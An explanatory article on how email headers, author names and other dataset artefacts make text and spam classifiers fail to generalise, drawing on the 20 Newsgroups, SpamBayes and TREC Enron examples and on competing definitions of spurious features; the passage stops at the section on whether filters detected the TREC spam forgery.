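# Features That Do Not Generalise: How Email Headers and Other Artefacts Make Classifiers Unreliable

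## Classifiers, features and the 20 Newsgroups example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as spam or ham (legitimate email). Developers seldom write the sorting rule by hand. They collect examples, label each with the right category, and run a learning algorithm that searches for a rule that reproduces those labels. The resulting classifier tends to do well on further examples from the same collection, but it can do much worse on examples from elsewhere because the rule may depend on coincidental patterns in the collection. For instance, if all the spam in the collection passed through one mail server that adds a line to every message, the classifier may learn to identify spam by that line and then miss spam sent through other servers.

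The correct category of an example is its *label*, and the examples that the algorithm learns from are the *training set*. A *feature* is any property of the input that the classifier can use. The simplest scheme for text makes every distinct word a feature and ignores word order, so each document becomes a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, a documentation page for the Python machine learning library scikit-learn, gives an example in which 2,034 discussion posts yield 34,118 features, of which the average post contains 159. The scheme represents "god" in an argument and "host" in an address line in the same way, each as a number in its own column.

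Before training, developers normally set some examples aside. Afterwards they run the finished classifier on these and count the share it gets right, its *held-out accuracy*. This catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training set. With several classes, or classes of unequal size, people often report an *F-score* instead. For any one class, precision is the share of documents assigned to it that really belong there, and recall is the share of documents belonging there that the classifier found. The F-score combines them:

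F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A precision of 0.9 with a recall of 0.5 gives an F-score of 0.64, below the plain average of 0.70, so a classifier cannot make up for poor recall with high precision alone. The *macro* F-score is the average of the F-scores for each class, with every class counting equally.

Both measures use examples from the same collection as the training set. That collection is a sample from some probability distribution p(x, y) over features x and labels y, and held-out accuracy estimates how often the classifier will be right on further draws from p. The data the classifier is later used on may follow a different distribution q(x, y). This difference is called a *distribution shift*. When it occurs, the estimate may still be about right or may be far off, and the held-out test cannot show which.

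### What a header contains

Emails and newsgroup posts open with a *header*, a block of named lines that record the sender, route, date and software. (Newsgroups are the discussion groups of Usenet, a worldwide message system older than the web.) Murchison et al. (2009), in *Netnews Article Format*, define the newsgroup format as a strict subset of the email format, so the two look much alike. Here is an invented post in the style of the early 1990s:

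```
From: mwren@physics.quillmore.edu (Martin Wren)
Path: newsfeed!quillmore!mwren
Newsgroups: alt.atheism
Subject: Re: Where do morals come from?
Message-ID: <1993Apr6.141207.2231@quillmore.edu>
Date: Tue, 6 Apr 1993 14:12:07 GMT
Organization: Quillmore University, Physics Department
Lines: 8
NNTP-Posting-Host: quark.quillmore.edu

In article <5512@lakemoor.com> jhale@lakemoor.com (J. Hale) writes:
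>Without a lawgiver there can be no law.

Nobody legislated the rules of chess either, and people
still manage to keep them.

-- 
Martin Wren    mwren@physics.quillmore.edu
```

Every post had to carry the first six lines, according to *Son of 1036* (Spencer, 2010), which describes the format as Usenet sites used it in the 1990s. The other lines were optional. NNTP-Posting-Host identifies the machine the author posted from. Spencer also describes three conventions for the text below the header: an attribution line that credits the earlier post, a ">" before each quoted line, and a signature after a line of two hyphens and a space.

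Only one sentence of this post is the author's own argument. The word "atheism" appears in the post once, in the Newsgroups line, which is also the label. A classifier that treats the whole text as a bag of words receives "nntp", "posting", "host", "organization", "article", "writes", "edu" and the author's name several times.

### Atheism against Christianity

The standard example of a classifier that relies on such material comes from 20 Newsgroups, a collection researchers have used for decades to compare text classification methods. The UCI KDD Archive's *20 Newsgroups* (1999) describes it as 1,000 articles from each of 20 groups, including subject lines, signatures and quotations. Each post's label is the group it came from. Cech, Wegen and colleagues (2024) note in *Standardness Clouds Meaning* that three versions circulate: the original 19,997 posts, a version of 18,846 with fewer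 headers and no duplicates, and one of 18,828 that keeps the From and Subject lines.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a support vector machine to distinguish posts on "Atheism" from posts on "Christianity", using single words as features. (A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.) It classified 94.0% of the held-out posts correctly. They then applied LIME, their method for showing which words drove a single prediction. For one post, those words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" is a fragment of the header NNTP-Posting-Host. The word occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class.

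A held-out test could not have exposed this, because the same accidental pattern appears in both the training and test data. *LIME*, an April 2016 blog post that introduced the method, reports that "Posting" appears in 21.6% of training posts and almost 20% of test posts, with only two Christian posts among them in each set. If the two classes were equal in size, a rule that used no words about religion, answering "atheism" wherever "Posting" occurs and "Christianity" otherwise, would be right on about 70% of the test posts.

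The problem extended beyond a single post. *Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (2018) summarised a whole classifier for the same two classes, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) with an accuracy of 0.92. Most of the words in the summary had little to do with either subject. "God" and "Christians" appeared, but in the lower levels, where they applied to fewer cases.

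For an estimate of performance outside Usenet, Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects from the DMOZ web directory and other hand-made lists. They also trained a second support vector machine on a cleaned version of the posts, from which they had removed by hand many of the words that would not carry over. The two classifiers, which also served in a test of whether people could pick the better one from explanations, scored as follows:

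| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the web pages. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would pick the classifier in the top row, which scores 5.4 points higher than the other on posts but 11.7 points lower on the web pages.

The table does not support blaming the headers for the whole fall from 94.0% to 57.3%, because web pages also differ from posts in length, tone and vocabulary, and the classifier trained on cleaned posts lost almost 20 points too. Comparing the two scores in the last column is more informative, since both classifiers learned from the same posts and were tested on the same 1,638 pages, and only the available words differed. With that many pages, the sampling error on each score is a little over one point, so the gap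 of 11.7 points is not due to chance. However, this result comes from one pair of classifiers on one set of pages. The gap may also understate the effect of the bad features, because the cleaning removed many of them but not all.

The labels are also a problem. Cech and colleagues read the first 100 posts from alt.atheism and judged only 26 of them to be about atheism. One of the others is an argument about television, designer drugs and the causes of depression, and is in the group only because of the thread it was part of. A classifier trained on such labels learns to recognise a set of correspondents as much as a subject, and should be expected to make mistakes on web pages about the subject even if the posts had never had headers. However, 100 posts from a single group, read in file order, are too little evidence for Cech and colleagues' conclusion that models trained on the assumption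 that label and subject match give meaningless results. The classifier trained on cleaned posts reached 69.0%, so something about religion evidently does carry over.

### Stripping the metadata

The scikit-learn library distributes the 18,846-post version, and its documentation contains a demonstration that anyone can rerun in a few seconds. The demonstration uses four newsgroups: alt.atheism, talk.religion.misc, comp.graphics and sci.space. Posts from before a certain date form the training set, and later posts form the test set. The classifier is naive Bayes, which gives each word a weight for each class based on how often the word occurs in that class's training posts. To score a new post for a class, it adds up the weights of the post's words.

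With unmodified posts, the macro F-score is 0.882. The ten most informative words for alt.atheism include "atheists" and "god", but also "keith", "livesey", "sgi", "caltech", "com" and "edu", which are pieces of names and mail addresses. A second documentation page, scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, traces "caltech" to the address of a regular participant, which recurs whenever software adds an attribution line to a reply to him. scikit-learn lists other such cues. Lines such as NNTP-Posting-Host and Distribution are more frequent in some groups than in others, university affiliations are informative, and the word "article" reflects how often members of a group quote one another. These are all *artefacts*, by-products of how the posts were written, sent and stored.

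Scikit-learn's loader has an option that deletes headers, signatures and quoted passages. Applying it to only the test posts lowers the same classifier's F-score to 0.773. Stripping the training posts too and retraining gives a score of 0.770.

The drop of 0.109 measures how much the classifier relied on the deleted material. The further 0.003 is about four posts out of 1,353, too few to be meaningful. Retraining naive Bayes on clean text was unlikely to recover any of the loss by shifting weight to the subject matter, because the algorithm sets each word's weight from that word's own counts. Deleting "host" from the training posts barely changes the weight of "orbit". Algorithms that fit all their weights together have more room to adjust, but the eight classifiers that scikit-learn compares on the stripped posts, several of which work this way, all have accuracies between 0.70 and 0.78.

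scikit-learn recommends stripping, and explains that the score will be lower "because it is more realistic". This is only partly true. Stripping also deletes honest evidence. The Subject line goes with the rest of the header, although it is the author's own summary of the topic and a reader would look there first. Quoted passages go as well, and by the count of Cech and colleagues they make up 16.5% of all lines in the collection. Some posts vanish altogether. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) found that 515 of the 18,846 had nothing left after stripping, and *ISBC* (2026), which required at least 20 remaining characters, had to drop 625. If the empty posts are spread evenly, about 37 of the demonstration's 1,353 test posts are blank, and a classifier can only guess at those. That alone would account for something under two of the eleven points. How the rest divides between artefacts and legitimate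 information, the demonstration cannot settle.

The score of 0.770 also doesn't predict performance beyond Usenet in those months, because the stripped test posts still come from the same groups as the training posts. In the religion example, even after cleaning, accuracy was 88.6% on held-out posts but 69.0% on the web pages.

### Names that survive the cleaning

Part of the reason is that a post can still identify its author after the header is removed. Ribeiro and colleagues report that, without the headers, their classifier used the names of prolific posters instead. Cech and colleagues counted 8,644 sender addresses in the collection, and the most active 3% of them account for 27% of the posts and about a third of the lines. If a few people write much of what appears in a group, their names, employers and favourite phrases predict the label very well while they keep posting there, but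 don't help to classify a web page.

Automatic stripping catches only some of this. The filter in scikit-learn looks for a closing block set apart by a blank line or dashes, and many signatures do not fit that pattern. Spencer was already complaining that people misunderstood and misused the standard delimiter. *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation* (2014) reports that a method for finding groups of related words, when run on filtered posts, produced some features that perfectly predicted individual authors. One of these authors ended every post with the same quotation about scepticism. scikit-learn's developers call the filtering "far from perfect" and leave it off by default.

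Researchers still use the collection, some with these cues removed and others with them left in. *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (2025) removes headers, signatures and quoted replies to reduce formatting and author cues, much as *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news corpus, strips datelines and news agency names. *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), however, demonstrates the task to a language model with a post from alt.atheism that keeps its subject line and attributions and contains one university's mail domain five times.

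## What makes a feature specific to its context

Within the newsgroup collection, the word "Posting" predicted the atheism group very well. It is a bad feature only because its association with the label does not hold in other kinds of text. A definition of a bad feature therefore has to refer to more than one source of data.

An *environment* e is a setting from which data come, such as one mail server, one corpus or one year. Each environment has its own probability distribution P_e(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y. Let Z be a feature of the input, such as the presence of a particular header line. Let E be the set containing the training environment and every environment where the developers intend to use the classifier.

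- Z is *predictive* in e if P_e(Y | Z) differs from P_e(Y), so that knowing Z changes the probability of the label.
- Z is *stable* over E if P_e(Y | Z) is the same for every e in E.
- Z is *context-specific* if it is predictive in the training environment but not stable over E.

*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) defines a set of features as invariant between two distributions if the probability of the label given the whole set is the same in both. Sets matter because a feature that is unstable on its own can be stable in combination with others. For example, the word "python" is probably much stronger evidence that a message is ham at a software firm than at a hospital. If we also know that the recipient is a programmer, the probability that a message containing the word is ham might be about the same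 in both places.

### When the share of spam changes

Taken literally, the definition catches too much. Suppose that at every mail server a certain header line appears in 40% of spam and 2% of ham, and that only the share of spam differs between servers. Bayes' rule gives:

| Share of spam in all mail | P(spam), line present | P(spam), line absent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.8% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 38.0% |
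| 10% | 69.0% | 6.4% |

Spammers and honest senders behave identically in all three rows, yet P(Y | Z) moves a long way. The reason is easiest to see in odds:

odds of spam given Z = [P(Z | spam) / P(Z | ham)] × overall odds of spam

The factor in square brackets is 20 here. If the overall odds change, either that factor or the left-hand side must change too. So when the share of spam varies, P(Y | Z) and P(Z | Y) cannot both stay fixed for any predictive feature.

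P(Y | Z) can also be stable while P(Z | Y) changes. Suppose the label Y is whether the recipient reports a message as spam, and the feature Z is whether the message has a flashing banner. If recipients everywhere report 90% of messages with a banner and 20% of the rest, P(Y | Z) is stable. But if half the mail at one company has a banner and a tenth at another, the share of reported messages with a banner is 82% at the first company and 33% at the second.

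If only the share of spam changes, the classifier is easy to correct. To move from the middle row of the table to the bottom one, a developer multiplies the odds of 20 by 1/9 and gets 2.2, which corresponds to the 69.0% in the table. Graham (2003) used a cruder fix in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, an account of a spam filter he wrote for his own mail. The proportion of spam he received fluctuated so much, even from hour to hour, that he assumed it was one half. The harmful features are those for which both P(Y | Z) and P(Z | Y) change, because no single correction works for them.

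### Artefacts, shortcuts, confounders, leakage and drift

Many researchers, including Arp and colleagues in their review of security research, call the link between a context-specific feature and the label a *spurious correlation*. Several other terms have overlapping meanings.

An *artefact* is a context-specific feature that comes from the way people collected, labelled or stored the data. For example, one mail server may add a line to all the spam in a collection. An artefact becomes a *shortcut* once a trained model uses it. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also reserves "shortcut" for spurious correlations that a model has learned. One can find an artefact by looking at the data, but has to examine the model to tell whether it is a shortcut.

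A *confounder* is a common cause of the feature and the label. Suppose a firm's sales staff publish their addresses, which attracts more spam, and their mail passes through a separate server, which adds its name to each header. The server's name then predicts spam without causing it, and will stop predicting it when the firm reorganises its network. Selection can also create a misleading association, even without a common cause. If an archive keeps ham only when the recipient answered it, "Re:" will look like stronger evidence of ham than it is.

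*Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines *data leakage* as the introduction of information about the target that should not be available to learn from. For example, an email may contain a line in which an older filter recorded its verdict. A new filter trained on such mail can copy the verdict, but will have nothing to copy once the old filter is gone. Leakage inflates measured accuracy and is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers documenting errors in 17 scientific fields, affecting 329 papers in total, and found leakage in every field.

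*Concept drift* is a change over time in the relation between features and label. It affected Graham's filter in January 2003, when two companies whose newsletters he received stopped sending them from their own servers and hired commercial bulk mailers. The newsletters' headers and text came to look much more like spam, and the filter began to reject them, even though nothing had been wrong with its training data.

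### Three awkward cases

Graham thought spam filters should use headers, although the newsgroup experiments seem to suggest discarding them. He compared his filter with one Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin described in 1998. Theirs caught 92% of spam and wrongly rejected 1.16% of ham, while his caught 99.5% and wrongly rejected under 0.03%. He believed the difference was mainly because they ignored headers, a decision he called "perverse".

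This explanation is partly a guess. Graham had not tried to reproduce their results, and he listed four other differences, including their very small training set of 160 spam and 466 legitimate messages. But his filter's word statistics support the narrower claim that headers contain useful evidence. The word "free" gave a spam probability of 65% in the body of a message and 98% in the Subject line.

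Graham's results are consistent with the newsgroup results because he both trained and used his filter on his own mail. His spam and legitimate mail came to the same mailbox, so the header lines his server added did not help distinguish the two. The remaining differences came from the senders. If a researcher takes legitimate mail from one source and spam from another, the lines added by the servers separate the classes perfectly, a problem that the developers of the open-source filter SpamBayes had to work around. Whether "the header" is context-specific therefore depends on which lines are meant and where the filter will run.

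The word "python" is a harder case because it has nothing to do with how the mail was stored. On a mailing list for Python programmers, it marks ham because ham on that list is about Python. It is a good feature for a filter that serves only that list, but in a filter meant for the general public it is context-specific, though not an artefact. Even in the right context, such words can be unreliable. Graham had trouble with offers of contract programming from companies in places such as Bulgaria because they used the same words as his real mail.

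Developers can sometimes make a feature generalise by defining it differently. Graham noted that the recipient's address, encoded in base-64 (a way of writing data in plain characters), was a very good sign of spam. One person's encoded address is useless for filtering anyone else's mail, but a feature defined as "contains the recipient's address in encoded form" could work for any mailbox.

Forgeable headers raise a different problem, which is that spammers have a reason to change them once filters start to use them. A line that bulk-mailing software writes and ordinary mail programs don't might be stable across every server and month on record, and spammers could still remove it. Graham mentions a company that would already run a customer's mail through SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, and report whether it would get through. So E has to include environments that the filter helps to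 create, and there are no data on these in advance. The developer has to ask instead how hard it would be for a spammer to change the feature without losing responses. A header is easy to falsify, but the sales pitch is harder to remove. Graham expected future spam to consist of neutral text and a link, but thought few people would respond to it.

He also saw an advantage in filters that differ from user to user. A spammer can test a message against a copy of a shared filter, but not against thousands of private ones, so features specific to one mailbox help defend against spam.

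### The causal account

The definition above leaves open how anyone could know that a feature is unstable before seeing the other environments. Several researchers have looked for the answer in causation. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, begin with a common kind of test, in which one changes a part of the input that should not matter and checks whether the prediction changes. Applied to email, let R be the route a message took, and let X(r) be the message as it would have looked had it taken route r, with all else the same. A classifier f is *counterfactually invariant* to R if

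f(X(r)) = f(X(r′)) for all routes r and r′.

If a message's route and its label are associated only through a confounder or through selection, the association can change whenever the mix of senders or the selection rule changes, even if people still write messages the same way. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the causal structure, the best invariant classifier in the training environment is also the best invariant classifier in other environments with the same structure. They consider only environments with the same P(Y), so their result does not cover changes in the share of spam.

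One experiment used Amazon reviews of clothing to train classifiers to predict whether readers had found a review helpful. The researchers defined "helpful" so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones counted as helpful in the training data. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learned to use the sentiment, and it did worse than chance on data where 80% of positive reviews and 20% of negative ones counted as helpful.

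The account is hard to apply because the analyst must already know the causal structure and choose R. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must also judge whether a given dependence is spurious. Nobody observes the same message arriving by two routes, so in practice one can check only the statistical consequences of invariance, which a classifier may satisfy without being invariant. Requiring invariance can also discard information that is useful in every environment. If spammers do prefer hijacked home computers, the route is real evidence of spam, and a filter that ignores it performs worse with no benefit in return.

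Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, add that people call features spurious for two quite different reasons. In judging whether a film review is positive, the director's name is irrelevant, and replacing it should leave the answer alone. The word "not" is another matter, since no reader could do without it, but it does not settle the answer by itself. They express the difference with two probabilities:

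- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the label would change if one replaced the feature in an example that has both the feature and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label in an example that has neither.

The director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency. The word "not" also has low sufficiency, but its necessity is high, so it would be a mistake to require a classifier to ignore it. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its sufficiency, and admit that, read strictly, this definition may make every feature in language spurious.

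### The statistical account

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in a task that requires understanding language, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two balanced classes, P(Y | Z) should be 0.5 for every word Z, and they consider any departure spurious. In their example, "amazing" usually goes with praise in film reviews, but a competent reader does not decide on the word alone, because it can also appear in sarcasm or after a negation.

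They model biased data collection as follows. Someone draws examples from an unbiased source and, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, throws the review away with probability r. For every positive review with the word that stays, 1 − r negative ones stay, so

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5 this is two thirds, and collecting more data in the same way will never bring it back to one half. More data only makes the bias easier to detect. The test statistic for an observed share p̂ among n examples is

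z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n).

A share of 55% is unremarkable with 100 examples (z = 1), but chance cannot explain it with 10,000 (z = 10). Gardner and colleagues ran a version of this test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first implies or contradicts the second, and found that a very large number of words departed from the ideal.

This definition is far too broad a guide to what a spam filter should avoid, because it would rule out nearly every word Graham's filter used. Gardner and colleagues concede that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful if the goal is accurate classification. They are concerned with datasets that measure understanding, and filtering spam doesn't require understanding.

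Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the account treats different kinds of features as alike. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may be associated with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as an insult. He builds a small grammar in which pizza and sushi are equally common and a number α sets how strongly pizza is associated with praise. The share of positive reviews among those about pizza is (1 + α)/2, so α = 0.6 gives 80%. Yet swapping "pizza" for "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment, so the word is informative about the label without affecting it.

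A feature can also matter without being correlated with the label. If writers negate exactly half of their sentences, whatever the sentiment, then "delicious" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews, so the word alone does not predict the sentiment. Changing it to "disappointing" still flips the meaning of every sentence it is in. Counting words therefore cannot show which features matter, and Eisenstein concludes that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the subject.

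*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) considers four training examples, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Every word is balanced across the two labels, but a model can still memorise the pairs and then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". The statistical account would then require balancing the pairs as well, then the triples, and so on, until every combination is balanced and there is nothing left to learn.

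### The purpose-relative account

If subject knowledge is needed anyway, spuriousness may depend on what the developers want. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers to see why researchers called a correlation spurious. Only 12 papers used the textbook definition, which is based on causation. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation failed to generalise. Researchers also said that the feature was irrelevant to the task (104 papers), that relying on it could do harm (80), or that a human would not use it (53). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

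The grounds for rejecting a feature can conflict. Email routing lines fail the human-likeness test because recipients do not read them, but they helped Graham's filter. A feature could also be perfectly stable, yet a mail provider should not use it because it leads to unfair treatment of some group of senders.

Bell and Wang observe that researchers rarely specify which distributions a correlation should generalise to. If a correlation had to hold in all possible distributions, every correlation would be spurious, because each one fails in some possible distribution.

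Their conclusion that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder" goes a little too far, at least for generalisation. The choice of E depends on the developers' purpose, but once they have written E down, whether P_e(Y | Z) is the same throughout it is a fact about the world that they can get wrong. The causal account then has a more modest use, which is to help people make informed guesses about environments that nobody has data on yet.

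### Are any features universal?

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested how good such guesses are on 16 prediction tasks, using data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset came divided into domains, so they could train models in one and test them in another. For each task, they picked out the features that almost certainly influence the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect.

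In all 16 tasks, models that used every available feature were at least as accurate, within sampling error, as models restricted to causes of the outcome, in both the training domain and the new one. Their accuracy generally dropped no more between domains than that of the restricted models. Adding effects of the outcome to its causes improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that included effects. Training methods that look for invariant relations, such as invariant risk minimisation, did no better than standard models given a broader selection of plausible causes.

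Some of this is because the restricted models had so few features. For hospital mortality, the causal set contained 5 of the 7,491 features, and in 7 of the 16 tasks a model trained on causes often did little more than predict the more common label. But models trained on the broader set of plausible causes did not beat those trained on all the features either.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks and found that many features labelled as causes were among those that shifted most between domains, while many of the others hardly shifted at all. They suspect wrong labels or unmeasured confounders. They may well be right, but this doesn't much help someone choosing features, who, like Nastl and Hardt, has only expert opinion to go on. The two sides don't disagree about the theory. Nastl and Hardt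 say their results leave the theory intact but cast doubt on how often its assumptions hold.

Whether a model should use non-causal features depends largely on how much their relation to the label changes after training. Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data in which the outcome depended on one causal feature and several non-causal ones. The model that used every feature predicted best when the relations stayed the same at test time, but when they reversed the sign of the non-causal relations, the model that used only the cause did better. Kostin and colleagues similarly argue from theory that knowing the causes helps mainly under large shifts, and that ordinary training often does better on realistic benchmarks because the invariant features are hard to identify and may predict weakly. A header line that identifies the source of the ham in a mixed collection is subject to large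 shifts, because its link to the label can vanish or reverse at the next server. Nastl and Hardt's results, which come from tables of survey and hospital data, therefore don't justify leaving such lines in.

A few labelled examples from the new environment can replace some of the guesswork. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear regression, with enough training data and a moderate change in the inputs, four times as many of these examples can tell apart candidate feature sets whose errors differ by a quarter as much. If the errors are too close for the number of examples, no method can reliably pick the better set.

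None of this reveals a feature that works everywhere, and there is little reason to expect one. Nastl and Hardt cite the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who argued that causal regularities often have a narrower scope than people suppose. They give the example of small school classes, which improved results in Tennessee but much less in California. Spam filtering faces a more basic obstacle because recipients can disagree about what counts as spam. Graham's filter rejected two newsletters that he had never asked for. He granted that they were arguably spam, but he counted them as ham because he had not been deleting them. Another recipient could have reported the same messages. No feature of the message alone can predict both labels, so a filter that serves both people needs information about the recipient.

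## Email headers in spam datasets

Testing a spam filter requires both spam and legitimate mail, known as ham, and ham is hard to get. Recording all the mail a mailbox receives is easy, but Cormack (2006), in *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, thought it nearly impossible to get permission to publish it from the owner and all the correspondents. Blanking out the sensitive parts is laborious, and Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, warns that it can also remove information a filter needs. The creators of Spambase, the first public spam collection, protected privacy by publishing only 57 numbers for each message, mostly the frequencies of certain words and characters.

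Researchers have often taken legitimate email (ham) from a public source, such as a mailing list, and spam from somewhere else. Ling-Spam, which many early studies used, combines 2,412 messages from a list for linguists with 481 spam messages from other sources.

Suppose that all the ham in a collection comes from source A and all the spam from source B. Then for any feature Z,

P(spam | Z) = P(source B | Z).

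Within that collection, a classifier can identify spam perfectly by recognising mail from source B. This is usually much easier than recognising spam by its content, because mail servers and mailing-list software add their own lines to every header. Collecting more mail from the same two sources does not fix the problem and, as with the newsgroup posts, testing on held-out mail from the collection does not reveal it.

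### The SpamBayes collection

The developers of SpamBayes encountered this problem in August 2002. One of them, Tim Peters, had drawn 20,000 ham messages at random from the archive of a mailing list for Python programmers. He took 13,750 spam messages from Bruce Guenter, who published the spam he received. In *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, Peters (2002) reported that all his early attempts had failed because some systematic difference between the two archives made the task trivial.

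He found several such differences. Mailman, the program that ran the list, had added its own header lines to every ham message and put the list's name in every Subject line. The spam headers contained many clues about Guenter's addresses. The spam archive ended each line with the two control characters that Windows uses, while the ham archive used the single one that Unix uses. A reader would never notice this difference, but it was a decisive clue for an experimental version that used short runs of characters instead of words.

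Peters converted the line endings and ignored all the headers. He knew the headers contained useful evidence, but in this collection they were "killer-good clues for accidental reasons". If he had suppressed only the misleading lines, he would have been testing both the algorithm and his own judgement about which lines were misleading.

Ten days later he looked at the headers again, using a colleague's scheme that counts how often each kind of line occurs in a message and lets the classifier work out which counts matter. Peters (2002), in *test sets?*, gives the results, of which these are a selection:

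| Header line | Spam messages | Ham messages | Where the line comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mailman-Version | 19 | 3,559 | The list software |
| List-Id | 19 | 3,559 | The list software |
| Newsgroups | 0 | 3,093 | A link between the list and Usenet |
| Path | 0 | 3,053 | A link between the list and Usenet |
| Received, eight times | 519 | 0 | Mail servers along the route |

Of the 3,578 messages with an X-Mailman-Version line, 99.5% are ham. A filter that learned this would be nearly useless to anyone whose ham does not come through a Mailman list.

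The last row is harder to judge. Peters expected the number of Received lines to be a good clue, because spam may travel by more roundabout routes. That is plausible, but receiving servers also add these lines, so the number depends partly on whose mailbox the message reached. By the next day he was leaving out the Received lines too, although several people thought they might be the most valuable part of the header. Peters (2002) explained in *understanding high false negative rate* that, with his collections, he could not add more header lines without "getting major benefits for bogus reasons". He had already concluded that he should stop trying to work around the flaws in his test data and get better data.

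Peters's exchange with another developer suggests how useful headers can be when ham and spam share a source. The other developer trained and tested a filter on ham and spam from his own mail folders. When he let it use most of the header lines, the average share of spam it missed over twelve tests fell from 6.5% to 4.8%, and the share of ham it rejected fell from 0.9% to 0.6%. These figures are only a rough indication, because Peters was not sure exactly what the developer had changed.

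In October, Popiel (2002) tested three header options in *Mining the headers* and found that two helped. The third, which counts header lines, made his results slightly worse, although counting header lines had separated Peters's two archives almost perfectly. The SpamBayes developers later reported in *Background Reading* that a filter could do very well with headers alone or message text alone, and did best with both. This agrees with Graham's case for using headers.

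### Traces of the source in the text

Peters was willing to publish the error rates he got by ignoring the headers. His program split the text of each message at the spaces and trained on 4,000 ham and 2,750 spam messages. On four further batches of the same size, it misclassified about 0.7% of the ham and between 5.2% and 5.6% of the spam.

The figure for ham was too pessimistic because some of the labels were wrong. The first three "errors" Peters looked at were a chain letter, a share tip and an advertisement from a bag manufacturer in Hong Kong. All three were spam that had reached the list, and the classifier had identified them correctly.

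Peters regarded the results as a minimum that a filter using the headers should be able to beat. But his list of the most useful words shows that the text still identified the source. The classifier judged each message by its fifteen strongest clues. In the four tests, covering 27,000 messages, "wrote:" was among those clues 8,060 times and "Python" 7,830 times, both as near-certain signs of ham. Another strong sign of ham was ">>>", the Python interpreter's prompt.

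The most useful sign of spam was "<br>", the HTML code for a line break, because hardly anyone on the mailing list sent HTML mail. In a mailbox that receives newsletters and order confirmations, the same code counts against legitimate messages. The SpamBayes developers later found that HTML codes such as "font" and "table" tend to occur together, so a filter trained on HTML spam unnecessarily penalised legitimate HTML mail. They got their best results by removing most of these codes.

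Some of the clues probably carry over to other mailboxes. The word "wrote:" comes from the line that introduces a quoted message, and people reply to one another in most mailboxes. However, the error rates do not measure how much of the filter's success depended on such clues and how much on clues specific to the Python list. They are a reasonable estimate for a filter that protects that list, but not a minimum for filters used elsewhere.

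Users who trained SpamBayes on their own mail could have the same problem. Several used current spam and old ham, and their filters quickly learned that any message with 2001 in its Date line was ham, a clue that no new message contains. Worse, if all the training spam is from 2002 and all the ham from 2001, "2002" becomes evidence of spam, and every legitimate message that arrives in 2002 contains it. The SpamBayes project advises people to take ham and spam from the same sources wherever possible, and otherwise to make sure the filter cannot use the differences.

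### Disguising the spam

The most elaborate attempt to build a better public collection came from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations organised by the US standards agency NIST, after it added a spam track in 2005. In *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, Cormack and Lynam (2005) describe building a collection of 92,189 messages from the mail of the collapsed energy company Enron. A federal regulator had released the mail during an investigation.

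Other researchers had already prepared a tidy version of the Enron mail, but without the original headers. Cormack and Lynam went back to the regulator's files and found about 100,000 messages with headers, of which 43,000 had a Received line, a sign that the header was more or less complete. Only about 5% of these were spam. They therefore added some 50,000 spam messages from 2005 and disguised them:

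- They altered the headers to make the spam look as if Enron's mail server had received it between summer 2001 and summer 2002.
- In the address lines and the text, they replaced the names and addresses of the real recipients with those of Enron employees.
- They ran two existing filters, SpamAssassin and Bogofilter, on the result and searched the word lists that these had learned for remaining artefacts.

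The researchers removed the handful of errors that the search found in the added messages. Some messages had daylight saving time wrong, for example, and others named the wrong version of the server software.

TREC also used three private collections, known as Mr. X, S. B. and T. M., each containing one person's mail. The owners of these collections ran the competing filters themselves, so nobody else had to see the mail. Each filter received the messages in date order and was given the correct label for each one after classifying it.

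### Did the filters use the forgery?

Cormack and Lynam had predicted large anomalies in the results for the public collection, but found that these results differed from those for the private collections no more than the private results differed from each other. In an article the following year, Cormack wrote that the results indicated that no filter had detected the forgery.

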